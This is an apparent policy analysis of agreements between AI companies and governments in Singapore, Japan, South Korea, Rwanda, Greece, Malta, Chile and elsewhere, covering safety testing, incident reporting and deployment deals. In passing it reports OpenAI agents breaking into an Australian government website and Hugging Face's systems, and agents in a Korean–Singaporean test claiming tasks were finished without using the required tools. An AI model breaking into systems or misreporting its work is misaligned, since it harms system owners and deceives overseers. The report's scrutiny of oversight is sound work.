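In the weeks before the October signing, Singapore's ministers asked for stronger arrangements than any of the four memoranda is known to contain. In a speech to the UN General Assembly on 26 September, Foreign Minister Vivian Balakrishnan, who thought it too late to ask for a pause in AI development, called for institutions that could set safeguards and standards (Garekar 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). On 12 October, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong called for an independent global body that could audit AI systems and tighten its requirements over time (Zaidi 2026, *PM Wong calls for an independent global body to oversee AI policies*). Singapore could not create such a body through a national memorandum or impose one on American companies by itself.

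The other request was for prompt warning of incidents, after the OpenAI agent's break-in at an Australian government website. AsiaOne's *'Cannot wait for others to tell us'* (2026) reports that Alex Yam, a member of Singapore's parliament, asked there on 7 October whether AI developers had to notify the authorities promptly of incidents. Tan Kiat How, a minister of state, cited no such duty. Tan said that Singapore "certainly welcomes" companies taking responsibility, that it could not simply wait for others to report attacks, and that the government would keep its reporting rules under review. The OpenAI memorandum was almost five months old by then, and if it had contained a duty to report incidents, this would have been an obvious time to mention it.

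K. Shanmugam, the coordinating minister for national security, put the request to the companies directly at a cybersecurity conference the following week. *S’pore asks AI firms for full transparency after Australian government hack* (Chee, 2026) reports that he met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon, and wanted them to tell governments about incidents "in real time". He said the companies were cooperative, but that it was still "a work in progress". AsiaOne's *Govt seeking co-operation with frontier AI firms on transparency and early warning* (2026) quotes him on the bargaining position: "We are all now dependent on these major tech companies." He also defended limits on who may use the most advanced cyber tools, comparing them to powerful weapons. Singapore therefore accepts that companies should restrict such tools, and its interest is in being one of the trusted users.

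Sellitto replied the next day, at the press conference on the memorandum, that Anthropic was committed to sharing information about incidents of concern with governments "as quickly as we responsibly can", and to helping them understand and regulate the technology. The first part is a real commitment, and it goes beyond anything the Australian memorandum contains on incidents. But Anthropic decides which incidents are of concern and how quickly it can responsibly report them. OpenAI waited at least 29 days before telling Australia about the break-in, and a company that did the same could argue that it had needed the time to investigate. Shanmugam's "real time" would leave much less room for that argument. The second part does not go as far as endorsing Wong's global body. The memorandum lists incident response as a subject for technical exchange, so the two sides could work out a deadline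 there, but they have not announced one.

AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) reports that two weeks later Wong proposed another approach to a virtual meeting of the European Commission and 22 countries. Interested countries would agree on categories of incident and on what information to share, then exchange it securely, much as aviation authorities learn from one another's near misses. Wong observed that current knowledge about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, four of which had agreements with Singapore by then.

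The pilot could run without the companies' consent, because governments and other users also come across serious failures and could report them to each other. A small state would learn from cases it would never see on its own, including those below the threshold for mandatory reporting. But governments can report only the failures they notice. Australia's security agencies did not detect the OpenAI agent, so a pilot without the companies would have missed the incident that prompted Singapore's ministers to ask for faster warnings.

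## Japan and South Korea: cooperation with safety institutes

Anthropic had signed two similar agreements in Asia before it signed with Singapore. In October 2025 the Japan AI Safety Institute signed a memorandum of cooperation with the company on methods for evaluating models. In June 2026 South Korea's science ministry signed a memorandum under which Anthropic and the Korea AI Safety Institute are to evaluate the safety of the company's models in Korean. It also covers sharing information about cyber threats that involve AI. Both institutes have people who can judge how a model behaves in Japanese or Korean, and a developer in San Francisco is short of such people. This gives the institutes some influence over how companies test models, but there is no public sign that either has influenced a release.

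### What each side has disclosed

Neither signed text appears to be public, though Japan has disclosed more than South Korea. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました* (2025), a notice of the signing on 29 October, gives the memorandum's formal title and a summary in Japanese and English. Anthropic and the institute agree to share what they know about "methods for companies to evaluate" AI models' capabilities, limitations and risks. The words "for companies", which also appear in the Japanese version, limit this to how developers test their own models. The two sides could therefore do everything in the summary through meetings, without the institute testing Claude.

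The Japanese and English versions of the institute's notice differ slightly on the purpose. In the Japanese version, the cooperation supports work on internationally applicable "common standards" (共通基準), while the English version refers to "tools and benchmarks". The Japanese wording is a little more ambitious, because a benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, while a standard can also define what counts as a pass. The signed text is probably in English, since even the Japanese version gives the formal title only in English, so the milder English wording may be closer to it.

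Anthropic and the institute describe the Japanese agreement in similar terms, as collaboration on evaluation methods and on monitoring trends. In its announcement, Anthropic also mentions the American and British institutes' joint evaluation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which could suggest to readers that Japan gets similar access.

The public record for South Korea consists of the company's announcement and press reports of the ministry's. According to *정부, 앤트로픽과 'AI 안전' 협력 체결…글로벌 AI 동맹 확대* (김, 2026), the two sides plan to evaluate safety and misuse risks in a Korean-language setting and to cooperate on red-teaming AI agents, which means deliberately attacking them to find weaknesses.

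According to the same report, they agreed to share threat information "promptly" (신속히). That word does not appear in the company's account or in the English report by the news site DigitalToday. If it is in the memorandum, it is a loose commitment on timing, with no deadline in hours or days. The commitment also concerns threats in general, so it is not clearly a commitment to share incidents. A company could share what it knows about criminals using AI without disclosing a break-in by one of its own AI agents.

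Anthropic says the Korean memorandum is meant to support "safe and responsible adoption of AI across the public sector". Neither press report of the ministry's announcement mentions that aim. It would suit Anthropic, which had just opened an office in Seoul.

| | Japan, October 2025 | South Korea, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government signatory | The safety institute | The science ministry |
| Evaluation | Exchange of information on methods | Safety and misuse evaluation in Korean; red-teaming of agents |
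| Cybersecurity | Absent from the summary | Joint analysis; sharing of threat information |
| Access to models before release | Absent from both accounts | Absent from all accounts |

The Korean agreement is the more practical of the two because it covers evaluating models, not just discussing methods. But the institute could evaluate Claude in Korean after launch, using the same version as everyone else.

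One piece of evidence suggests that Japan has had more access than its memorandum indicates. When Anthropic announced its Australian agreement on 1 April 2026, it named Japan alongside the United States and the United Kingdom in describing arrangements that had given governments early access. But the Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), published the day before, describes the British and American institutes as already evaluating models with companies and adds that "Japan also needs to explore cooperation to conduct AI safety assessments". The institute would be unlikely to write this if it were regularly testing unreleased versions of Claude. Anthropic may have been describing the three countries as a group, or Japan may have had some early access that nobody has announced.

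### South Korea got access by another route

South Korea gained access to restricted models in 2026, but not through its safety memorandum. Officials were worried about what attackers might do with Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking skills. Asia Business Daily's *MSIT and Anthropic Discuss 'Mythos' Issues* describes a meeting on 11 May at which the ministry asked Anthropic for information to help South Korea address vulnerabilities in advance. The ministry also wanted to join Project Glasswing, through which selected organisations use Mythos to find and fix security flaws. DigitalToday listed the lack of a memorandum with Anthropic and White House opposition to expanding the project among the reasons to doubt that the ministry would be able to join.

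Reuters reported on 3 June that the Korea Internet & Security Agency had nevertheless secured access to Mythos, about two weeks before the ministry signed. The ministry had already joined OpenAI's access programme for governments in late May, and Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT Teams Up with OpenAI on Security Response* says this gave it the company's latest models. Both programmes are for governments that want to protect their networks. They may be more valuable to South Korea than a few days of pre-release testing, but they don't involve officials in deciding whether a model is safe to launch.

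Access of this kind can also disappear quickly. The American export order of 12 June restricted South Korea's access to Mythos, and Korean companies asked Anthropic about their status, as SBS Star's *South Korea's Access to Anthropic's 'Mythos' Restricted by U.S. Export Controls* reported. The ministry signed its memorandum within a week of the order. A memorandum between Seoul and Anthropic could not have prevented the restriction, because Washington was not a party to it. Nam (2026), in *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty*, relays calls for South Korea to use its place in the chip supply chain as leverage, though few smaller states have anything comparable.

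### Why companies need help with languages

Developers do much of their safety training and testing in English, so the gaps that Singapore's testers look for in Malay can also appear in Japanese and Korean.

The Japanese and Korean institutes both took part in a joint test of two models with public weights, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) describe the exercise in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. Nine members of an international network of institutes took part, led by Singapore's. The full set of 699 prompts per language covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its rules. The institutes produced more than 6,000 new translations from English originals, some by machine, and native speakers checked them.

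A third model then rated each answer as acceptable or not, and human annotators reviewed the ratings. Where they disagreed with the model, the human rating was used. Safeguards were generally a little weaker outside English, even in Japanese and Mandarin, but every language was within about 10–15% of the English result. More than 80% of answers were acceptable for one model and more than 60% for the other. The models were weakest against jailbreaking and strongest on intellectual property.

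The gap in the scores is modest, and the details of the exercise are stronger evidence for using local testers. In Japanese and Korean, the models tended to avoid a flat refusal, which would have sounded impolite. A fluent speaker can tell whether a polite deflection is a refusal, but an automated judge may misclassify it. Translated prompts can also be poor tests. For example, a Japanese prompt that keeps its English names tests the model on a mixture of languages that a real user might never type. Vij and colleagues recommend adapting prompts to each culture, which is slow work for anyone who doesn't live in that culture.

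The reported results are only indicative, because they come from a single run per language and most languages had few annotators. The testing took place in the first half of 2025, when both models were already well behind the frontier.

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a newer and much smaller experiment, which tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on harmful requests in six languages. The model gave unsafe answers to none of the 75 English prompts, but to 35 of the 375 prompts (9.3%) in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. With only 75 prompts, the true English rate could be as high as about 4%. A machine translated the prompts and another model graded the answers, so the experiment has some of the weaknesses that the institutes warned about. It also didn't test Japanese or Korean.

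Neither test measures the gap for the latest version of Claude in Korean. The institute and Anthropic could provide that figure under the agreement with South Korea if they carry out the evaluation and publish the results.

### What has followed so far

Neither agreement has publicly produced a joint test, a joint report or a change to a model, though in Japan's case there has been time for one. *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介* (春夏冬, 2026) reproduces the Japanese institute's list of international activities up to October 2026. After the signing with Anthropic, the list has a conference in Hiroshima, a memorandum with OpenAI and a workshop with the Korean institute. The Japanese institute's annual report covers the Anthropic memorandum in two sentences and mentions no results.

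The Japanese institute has tested Claude, though apparently not as part of the agreement. In an evaluation of how well models write attack code, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 5.22 points out of 16, compared with 2.80 for the Chinese model GLM-5.2. The institute could have run such a test on the commercial version as an ordinary customer.

The Japan AI Safety Institute's size probably limits what it can do. In March 2026 it had about 30 staff, some of them part-time, compared with about 200 at the British institute. It attributes this to a general shortage of AI specialists and the limits on civil servants' pay and conditions. The government plans to roughly double its staff, and the institute intends to build its own facilities for evaluating frontier models. For now, it might struggle to do much with an unreleased model if Anthropic offered it one for three days.

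Japan's second agreement has weaker wording than its first. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました* (2026) says the memorandum it signed with OpenAI on 29 May "aims to explore opportunities for cooperation". In the first agreement, according to the Anthropic summary, the two sides agreed to exchange something specific.

The Korean institute has done more testing but has published little of it. *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로* (이, 2026) reports that the institute evaluated 42 Korean and foreign models between January 2025 and April 2026, then released the models' names and what the tests covered, but not the results. The institute published its first detailed report on 15 June 2026, three days before the ministry announced the Anthropic memorandum. The report covers a joint test with Singapore of whether AI agents leak sensitive data during ordinary tasks. Agents that did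 the work well did not necessarily handle the data safely, and some reported tasks as finished when they had not used the tools those tasks required.

These findings are useful, but the report calls the models A, B and C, so a hospital choosing between them could not tell which to avoid. Kim Myung-joo, the institute's director, said it would publish as much as possible in future "unless the company refuses", but might still withhold some names at a company's request. The power to publish gives the institute part of its leverage as an evaluator, and under this policy a company can remove that power by objecting.

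The institute also signed its own memorandum with OpenAI on 17 June, covering evaluation that reflects Korean language and society. The ministry's earlier memorandum with OpenAI is better known for data centres. DigitalToday reports that the institute and OpenAI had yet to settle the specific tasks and schedule. The Korean agreements were less than six months old in early December, so the lack of results is less informative about them than about Japan's.

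### Influence over methods and over releases

The two institutes could realistically influence how companies test by supplying test material. Japan has already done this for the joint exercise, which used 48 prompts per language from AnswerCarefully, a dataset that Japan's National Institute of Informatics developed. Japan's safety institute is now building a larger set of benchmarks, JAI-Trust, through eight working groups on subjects such as bias, disinformation, jailbreaking and agents.

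If Anthropic ran one of these benchmarks on every new model before launch, the institute would influence even models it had no early access to, at little cost to the company. Outsiders could check this, because developers publish technical reports with new models and name many of the tests they ran. If one of those reports included a Japanese or Korean institute's benchmark, that would be better evidence of the institute's influence than another signed agreement.

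Even then, Anthropic would choose the pass mark and decide how to respond to a failure. Neither agreement is known to give an institute access to a model before launch or any say over the launch date. Anthropic can give outsiders much deeper access when it wants to. It says it is giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, the nonprofit that is also reviewing the British institute's records of the Mythos 5 incident.

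Skill in a national language also gives a government limited bargaining power, because others have it too. In June 2026 the Korean telecoms company KT released XL-SafetyBench, a set of 5,500 test items reflecting the languages and cultures of ten countries, including South Korea and Japan. 서 (2026), in *KT, AI 안전성·문화적 민감성 평가 벤치마크 'XL-SafetyBench' 공개*, reports that 17 experts from companies, public bodies and universities worked on it. A developer can use material like this, or hire Korean speakers in its Seoul office, without going through the institute. A government institute can still give the company legitimacy through its official standing, and possibly information from the security services.

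In *AI 위험 검증하는 나라로…韓, '제3자 평가국' 노린다* (김, 2026), Kim, the institute's director, says South Korea would be willing to evaluate American and Chinese models if neither country would let the other inspect its own. Kim called this a hope for now, because South Korea would first need the technology and skill to evaluate frontier models, and said the institute had spent two years trying to catch up with Britain's.

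Japan and South Korea might achieve more by working together. They have a similar problem with models that developers test mainly in English, and a company would find it harder to ignore a benchmark backed by two large markets. Their institutes held a first joint technical workshop on 8 and 9 October 2026, where 30 researchers and engineers discussed multilingual evaluation and other subjects. The institutes did not announce a joint benchmark or a date for further work.

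## Rwanda, Greece, Malta and Chile: AI in schools and public services

Between September 2025 and November 2026, Greece, Rwanda, Malta and Chile each signed a deployment agreement with OpenAI or Anthropic to get more people using the company's products. No public account of these agreements mentions access to models for safety testing. Unlike Japan and South Korea, which could offer the companies skilled testers, these four governments mainly offer users. In return they get licences, credits and training that would otherwise cost them a good deal.

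None of the four agreements appears to be public. Malta's government has refused to publish its text, and the newspaper *El Mercurio* has read and described Chile's. For Greece and Rwanda there are only announcements and press reports, so outsiders cannot tell which clauses are missing.

| Agreement | What the company supplies | What the state supplies | Length | When free access ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
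| Greece–OpenAI, September 2025 | ChatGPT Edu, with about 5,000 student licences at first; help with teacher training; credits for startups | 20 schools, teachers' time, oversight | Unknown; the pilot continues into 2026–27 | Unknown |
| Rwanda–Anthropic, February 2026 | 2,000 Claude Pro licences, coding tools, credits, training | The time of developers, teachers and health officials | Three years | Unknown |
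| Malta–OpenAI, May 2026 | ChatGPT Plus for everyone who finishes a course | The course, distribution and possibly money | One year per person | Unknown |
| Chile–OpenAI, November 2026 | Training and startup support, with details to follow | Officials' time, including monthly meetings | Unknown | Public bodies pay for specific projects |

### Greece: a pilot in 20 schools

Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis and several ministers signed the Greek memorandum on 5 September 2025. It is part of OpenAI for Countries, the company's national partnership programme, which began in May 2025. Upper-secondary schools get ChatGPT Edu, a version of the chatbot for schools and universities. According to OpenAI (2025), the company helps design the teachers' training, provides technical support and advises on classroom use. The Onassis Foundation, a Greek philanthropic organisation, has the larger role of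 introducing teachers to the tool and managing the pilot day to day. The announcement does not specify the price of the licences or who pays for them.

Migliorisi's *Greece, ChatGPT enters schools* describes a cautious timetable. Teachers in 20 schools would train in October and November 2025, then use ChatGPT over the winter to prepare lessons, exercises and paperwork. From March 2026 they would learn how to supervise students' use, starting with the oldest students. In the 2026–27 school year teachers and students are to use it in parallel, but only in schools that have successfully completed the earlier stages. The roughly 5,000 student licences average about 250 per school.

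The choice of schools will make the results hard to interpret. OpenAI says the schools reflect Greece's regional and socio-economic diversity. According to Migliorisi, most are model and experimental schools, and six more are Onassis public schools, a new type that the foundation supports. Fotopoulou, in *Who gets to build the AI-powered classroom?*, calls the Onassis schools selective. Success in these schools would reveal little about an ordinary school where teachers complain that the heating runs for an hour a day in winter and the sockets don't always work.

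The foundation also sits on the task force that oversees the pilot, alongside the prime minister's office and the education ministry, so it will help judge its own work. OpenAI expects the programme to spread across the school system after "successful outcomes", but nobody has published a definition of success, and there doesn't seem to be a public evaluation yet.

Greece has disclosed more about data protection than the other three governments. Migliorisi reports that Greece's contracts with OpenAI prohibit selling or sharing data collected in schools, and that the company should not train its models on that data. The ministry also started the impact assessment that EU data protection law requires. These protections come from the contracts and the law. Fotopoulou reports that the memorandum itself is not legally binding.

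It is unknown whether the contracts let Greece audit OpenAI or require the company to report incidents. Reporting matters in schools because a chatbot can harm a pupil without leaking any data. Before the pilot began, an American family sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, which they attributed to psychological dependence on ChatGPT. A ban on selling data would not require OpenAI to tell the Greek ministry about a similar case.

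Teachers have objected to the plan. Some members of OLME, a federation that represents about 85,000 teachers, fear that software will gradually take over their role. Others think AI will reinforce an exam system that already rewards memorisation. Fotopoulou writes that in March 2026, 22 civil society organisations and experts complained that teachers, parents and students had been largely absent from the consultation.

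The government answers that students already use ChatGPT on their own, so an organised and supervised version is an improvement. It has also made participation voluntary for teachers and ruled out using AI to assess students. Students' existing use is a good argument for training and rules, but a weaker one for choosing one company's product.

The startup programme has its own memorandum, which OpenAI planned to sign with the development ministry and Endeavor Greece, an organisation that supports entrepreneurs, the day after the first memorandum. Selected startups get credits for OpenAI's technology, mentoring from its engineers, workshops and a visit to its San Francisco headquarters. OpenAI did not announce the number of startups or the size of the credits. The organisers promised an impact report. It may be the first systematic evidence from either half of the Greek partnership, though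 the organisers would be reporting on their own programme.

### Rwanda: three years without numerical targets

Rwanda and Anthropic signed their memorandum on 17 February 2026, covering education, health and software development in government. The only large number in Anthropic's announcement is 2,000 licences for educators to use Claude Pro, the paid version of its chatbot. Those licences come from an education agreement of autumn 2025, which the memorandum "formally codifies". They would cost $480,000 a year at $20 a month each, the price of ChatGPT Plus.

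Other accounts of the figure differ. The New Times, a Rwandan newspaper, describes 2,000 as a target for training teachers and civil servants. *Government of Rwanda and Anthropic strengthen partnership to advance AI*, from Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation, mentions access to AI tools for educators but gives no number. The licences and the training places may be for the same people. The education agreement also included Chidi, a learning companion that runs on Claude and is intended for eight African countries.

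The new parts of the memorandum include no quantities. Government developers get Claude, the coding tool Claude Code, hands-on training and API credits, which pay for requests that software sends to Claude. The New Times reports that private Rwandan developers will also get training and credits. Nobody has disclosed how many credits there are, so they could cover anything from some prototypes to a national service.

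On health, Anthropic "will support" the ministry's plans to eliminate cervical cancer and reduce malaria and maternal mortality. Elizabeth Kelly, who heads the company's Beneficial Deployments team, more cautiously told The New Times that AI "will be explored as a tool" for these goals. A single workshop for health officials would satisfy even the firmer wording, "will support".

The agreement sets no numerical targets. Kelly said Rwanda's own development benchmarks would be the measure of success. This respects the country's priorities but makes Anthropic's contribution almost impossible to judge. Vaccination and screening will probably deserve most of the credit for any fall in cervical cancer, and nobody will attribute a rise in malaria to Claude. The two sides could have chosen more direct measures, such as how many clinics use a tool or how much time it saves a nurse.

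Rwanda's contribution is mostly staff time, because government teams have to develop the applications with Anthropic. Officials told The New Times that the ICT ministry would coordinate deployment so that every application complied with national data protection policies. None of the accounts mentions audits or notification of incidents, though announcements often omit such terms.

The ministry stresses "strong country ownership", and Anthropic says it wants to respect local autonomy. The end of the agreement will test both statements, because neither side has explained who will pay for Claude after three years, or earlier if the credits run out. Neither appears to have published usage figures or an evaluation since the signing.

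### Malta: a free year for anyone who takes a course

Malta offers residents aged 14 and over, and Maltese citizens abroad, a free online course of about two hours on what AI is and how to use it responsibly. The University of Malta developed it with the Malta Digital Innovation Authority (MDIA), a state agency. Everyone who finishes gets a year's subscription to a paid AI product.

OpenAI (2026) announced a partnership to bring ChatGPT Plus to "all Maltese citizens" and mentioned no other supplier. According to the Government of Malta's press release, *Malta first in the world* (2026), people can choose between ChatGPT Plus and a personal subscription to Microsoft's Copilot. The government had introduced Copilot across the public service the year before.

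The value of the offer depends on how many people take it up. The Next Web (2026) estimated its retail value at roughly $130 million by multiplying the price of a year of ChatGPT Plus by a population of about 540,000, which assumes that every resident enrols. Far fewer have. More than 29,000 people registered and started in the first seven weeks, according to The Malta Independent's *More than 29,000 register for ‘AI għal Kulħadd’ programme* (2026). Economy minister Silvio Schembri has since said that about 32,000 people finished, according to Illum's *Il-Gvern jirrifjuta li jippubblika l-ftehim ma’ OpenAI minħabba informazzjoni kummerċjalment sensittiva*.

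The 32,000 people who completed the course make up about 6% of the population. If all of them had chosen ChatGPT Plus, their subscriptions would cost about $7.7 million at the retail price. The turnout is respectable for a voluntary course, but a $240 subscription is a generous reward for two hours' work. Completing the course is therefore weak evidence that people wanted to learn about AI, and no evidence that they now use it well.

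Malta has not disclosed what it pays. OpenAI's announcement promises citizens a year "at no cost to them", which leaves open whether the government pays. Emerging Europe's *Sovereign by subscription* reports that some of the money comes from a €100 million digitalisation fund in the 2026 budget. Illum reports that the government has refused to publish the agreement because it contains commercially sensitive information, but that Schembri is willing to show it to an opposition MP in confidence.

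Nobody outside the government and the company can check what the document contains, but its secrecy suggests a price or other commercial terms. If so, it may bind both sides more firmly than the Greek, Rwandan and Chilean memoranda, and it could also contain stronger terms on data or incidents.

Emerging Europe raises a more specific worry about privacy. It reports that people's use of ChatGPT is linked to a national identity record because they sign up with their electronic identity, and that the terms for storing their prompts and training models on them are not fully public. The official release suggests a looser link, in which users log in to the course with their electronic identity and then get access to the product by email. Such a link would not by itself let officials see anyone's conversations. A clear published statement would settle the matter, and EU rules may require one.

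The first free subscriptions will run out in about May 2027. Emerging Europe noted that neither Schembri nor George Osborne, the former British chancellor who runs OpenAI for Countries, had addressed the second year. Subscribers could start paying or return to the free version, or the government could renew the subscriptions. The government could afford to renew for 32,000 people, but renewing for the whole population at retail prices would cost more than the entire digitalisation fund. Continuing on the same terms therefore becomes harder as more people take the course.

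### Chile: training now, contracts later

Ximena Lincolao, Chile's science minister, and Sam Altman signed the Chilean memorandum in California in November 2026. It commits each side to very little. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups*, quotes OpenAI: "The MoU sets no investment or purchasing commitment." OpenAI and the science ministry plan to look at how AI could help with the ministry's paperwork and how to teach officials to use it safely. The company may also advise and mentor startups. The two sides had not agreed what each would provide when they signed, and a joint team will later set goals and write a first work plan.

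*El Mercurio* obtained the three-page memorandum, and Grupo de Diarios América carried the newspaper's report in *Así es el acuerdo entre OpenAI y el MinCiencia que firmó Lincolao* (2026). The memorandum lists ChatGPT Work, ChatGPT Edu, the coding tool Codex, and tools for cybersecurity and health among the products to explore. It rules out any commitment to minimum purchases or to infrastructure in Chile.

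24 Horas' *Chile y OpenAI sellan inédito acuerdo en Latinoamérica para modernizar servicios públicos* (2026) gave the public a more ambitious account of the memorandum, listing its aims as faster paperwork, data protection and direct solutions in areas such as health. The memorandum mentions opportunities in health and education, but a patient would benefit only if a public body later chose a project, funded it and signed a contract.

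The most definite item in the text is a monthly working meeting between the ministry and OpenAI's representatives. It does well on the five questions because outsiders could ask each month whether it took place. But OpenAI probably gains at least as much from the meetings as Chile does, because the company will learn what the ministry needs before any tender.

Chile is clearer than the other three countries about when free access ends. The first stage is free, but public bodies will have to pay if they decide to develop specific projects, according to El Mostrador's *Ministra Lincolao acuerda con OpenAI capacitar funcionarios* (2026). No prices are public.

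Most of the political argument has been about data. Gael Yeomans, a deputy from the left-wing Frente Amplio, wanted to know whether OpenAI would have access to Chileans' data and for what purposes. The memorandum doesn't authorise the company to access state databases, according to Cooperativa's *Datos estatales* (2026). It leaves the terms for data processing and information security to future contracts. Claudia López, a researcher whom Cooperativa interviewed, warned that those contracts could concentrate citizens' information in one supplier. The right time for scrutiny is when the contracts are drawn up, because they could transfer data and the memorandum doesn't. However, parliament and the press may give a routine contract less attention than they gave the memorandum.

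*El Mercurio*'s report mentions no clause on safety testing, audits or incident notice. The newspaper could have overlooked one, but a three-page agreement that postpones the data terms is unlikely to include a detailed duty to report incidents. Chile had a topical reason to ask for such a duty, because California sued OpenAI over alleged safety failures the day before the company announced the agreement. The lawsuit came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July.

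The memorandum is less than a month old, so there are no results to assess. Patricio Cofré, who leads data and AI work at the consultancy EY in Chile, welcomed the focus on training officials. But he said the project would need clear rules on data and measurable results, neither of which appears in *El Mercurio*'s description of the memorandum.

### The American export programme

The US government also has an interest in the Chilean agreement. In its announcement, OpenAI says the partnership has the support of the US Commerce Department's American AI Exports Program, in which the company is an "anchor partner". According to Constantin, the programme helps American AI companies win deals abroad, and Washington has also pushed federal financing for AI exports. It is unclear what the programme did for the agreement. There is no purchase to finance yet, so the help may have been mainly diplomatic.

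American officials are open about the commercial purpose. *Chile Artificial Intelligence*, a market guide from the US Commerce Department's International Trade Administration, describes the Chilean government's interest in AI as creating "opportunities for U.S. AI-related products and services". It cites an estimate that 78% of Chilean companies already use AI or are exploring it. Chile can modernise its public services while giving American companies new customers, but its ministers should not regard the programme as aid.

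The Commerce Department is also an awkward sponsor, since its secretary issued the June 2026 export order against Anthropic. Amigo (2026), in *IA Dependencia Consciente*, a paper for the Chilean think tank AthenaLab, argues the order showed that even partners of the United States can lose access to frontier AI. A memorandum with OpenAI would not protect Chile from a similar order. The export programme might make such an order less likely, since officials who promote American AI abroad will not want customers to think they could suddenly lose access to it. But that depends on whether those officials prevail in Washington.

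Chile has more to bargain with than most smaller states. Amigo describes it as a country that supplies critical inputs for AI but, in May 2026, still lacked access to the advanced capabilities those materials make possible. There is no sign that Lincolao's ministry used this supply as leverage in its talks with OpenAI. A science ministry doesn't control mineral exports, so the government would have had to negotiate as a whole.

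### Dependence on one supplier

Critics of these agreements worry most about what happens after the free period. Emerging Europe quotes Pierre-Carl Langlais, a co-founder of the French AI company Pleias, who compares the Maltese offer to how Amazon and Microsoft came to dominate cloud computing: "offering a ton of credits and then you're locked". Langlais's company sells its own AI, but the comparison is reasonable.

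How hard it is for a country to switch AI providers depends on what its people have built with the current one. A Maltese subscriber can switch from ChatGPT to another chatbot in a few minutes. The government already offers Copilot as an alternative and could presumably offer a third product to people who finish the same course. Emerging Europe therefore seems to overstate the difficulty when it argues that Malta could not easily move its citizens to a competitor without dismantling the programme. People will probably stay with a chatbot more out of habit than because of the programme.

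Greek teachers would lose more by switching. ChatGPT Edu lets them build customised assistants, for instance to plan history lessons or write maths quizzes at several levels. They would have to rebuild these for another product and might need new training. The ministry would also have to repeat its data protection assessment.

The risk is greatest for software that governments build themselves, as Rwanda plans to do and Chile may. A program that an official writes with Claude Code is ordinary software, so it keeps working if the government stops paying Anthropic. But a service that sends each citizen's question to Claude would stop working unless officials adapted it to another model and tested it again, as they would have to with Britain's GOV.UK assistant. Such a service also costs more to run as use grows, so a popular one would use up its free credits fastest and leave the ministry with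 the largest bill.

Free access can also bypass competitive tendering, because a ministry that pays nothing has no purchase to put out to tender. By the time it wants to pay, one company has a head start. Procurement rules commonly allow a direct award when only one supplier can do the job, which is easier to argue once a service depends on a particular model. None of the four governments is known to have broken its procurement rules. But Malta's deputy prime minister, Ian Borg, says diplomats put OpenAI in touch with the MDIA and the talks concluded quickly, which sounds more like a negotiation than a competition.

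The British memoranda state that signing gives the company no advantage in procurement. For Chile, *El Mercurio* reports only that the two sides must agree on any services separately, which allows a tender but does not require one.

Some Chilean criticism is about political influence more than cost. El Mostrador's opinion column *OpenAI en Chile* (2026) accepts that the state may use OpenAI's tools, but warns that the rush to modernise could give the company disproportionate influence over capacities and priorities that public decisions should shape. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, who holds Chile's national prize for applied sciences, asks whether the country wants to depend on "a company with so little ethics".

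Ministers reply that their citizens would otherwise go without. The Greek government makes this argument most concretely. University entrance exams in Greece sustain a large market in private courses, and the government says every student could have a free digital tutor. Rwanda's ICT minister, Paula Ingabire, wants AI systems that work at national scale and suit local conditions, which would be expensive to develop from scratch. Eduardo Cretton, a conservative deputy in Chile, said some critics seemed to want the state to remain a "pedal-powered tank" that sends people from one office to another without solving their problems.

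This reply is most convincing for training. A teacher or programmer who learns to use one company's model well can apply most of that skill to another's, so the country keeps the benefit when the licences expire. The reply is weaker for services with running costs, because a government that could not afford them at the start may still not be able to afford them three years later. The companies may extend free access or offer a discount, but a ministry with a popular service and no alternative would have little bargaining power.

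When Estonia's education minister, Kristina Kallas, announced a national school programme in February 2025, she had taken the precaution of opening talks with both OpenAI and Anthropic. The programme still started with ChatGPT Edu, for 20,000 students and 3,000 teachers, but OpenAI had reason to think it could lose the business. Greece and Chile are much larger than Estonia, so they could presumably have opened talks with more than one company too.

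However, having two American suppliers would not help against an American export order. Rwanda was four months into its three-year memorandum when the US government suspended Anthropic's two newest models. Rwanda's developers could presumably keep using older versions of Claude. Fotopoulou writes that the US government later eased the restrictions, but only for selected companies. She argues that Greece chose to depend on an American model instead of investing in its own AI capacity or seeking EU money for it.

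Greece could not realistically train a frontier model, but it would not need one to plan lessons. The Chinese models with public weights that Britain's institute tested were only months behind closed ones at hacking, and a similar lag would hardly matter for writing a maths quiz. Running such a model takes computers and skilled staff, which Greece could more easily pay for than Rwanda. The Greek government would also have to check the model's safeguards in Greek without a company's help, but no supplier could withdraw the weights once they were on government machines.

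## The United Arab Emirates, South Korea and Argentina: data centres

OpenAI for Countries, the programme behind the Greek school pilot, began as an offer to help governments build data centres. By early December 2026 the United Arab Emirates (UAE) had two finished buildings near Abu Dhabi, South Korea was still discussing with OpenAI what to build, and Argentina had a letter of intent. The UAE had also won much easier access to American chips. There is no sign that any of the three governments obtained a right to test a model.

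### What OpenAI offered in May 2025

The programme is part of Stargate, the data-centre venture that OpenAI had announced that January with Oracle and SoftBank. According to OpenAI (2025), the company would help build data centres in partner countries, adapt ChatGPT to their languages and public services, keep improving its security controls, and help raise a fund for start-ups in each country, using both local money and OpenAI's. It hoped for ten projects in the first phase.

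Partner countries "would invest in expanding the global Stargate Project". OpenAI's security document for the programme specifies that this money goes to Stargate "here in the U.S." OpenAI therefore expects a partner to help pay for computing capacity in America as well as at home. Neither document gives a sum or a ratio.

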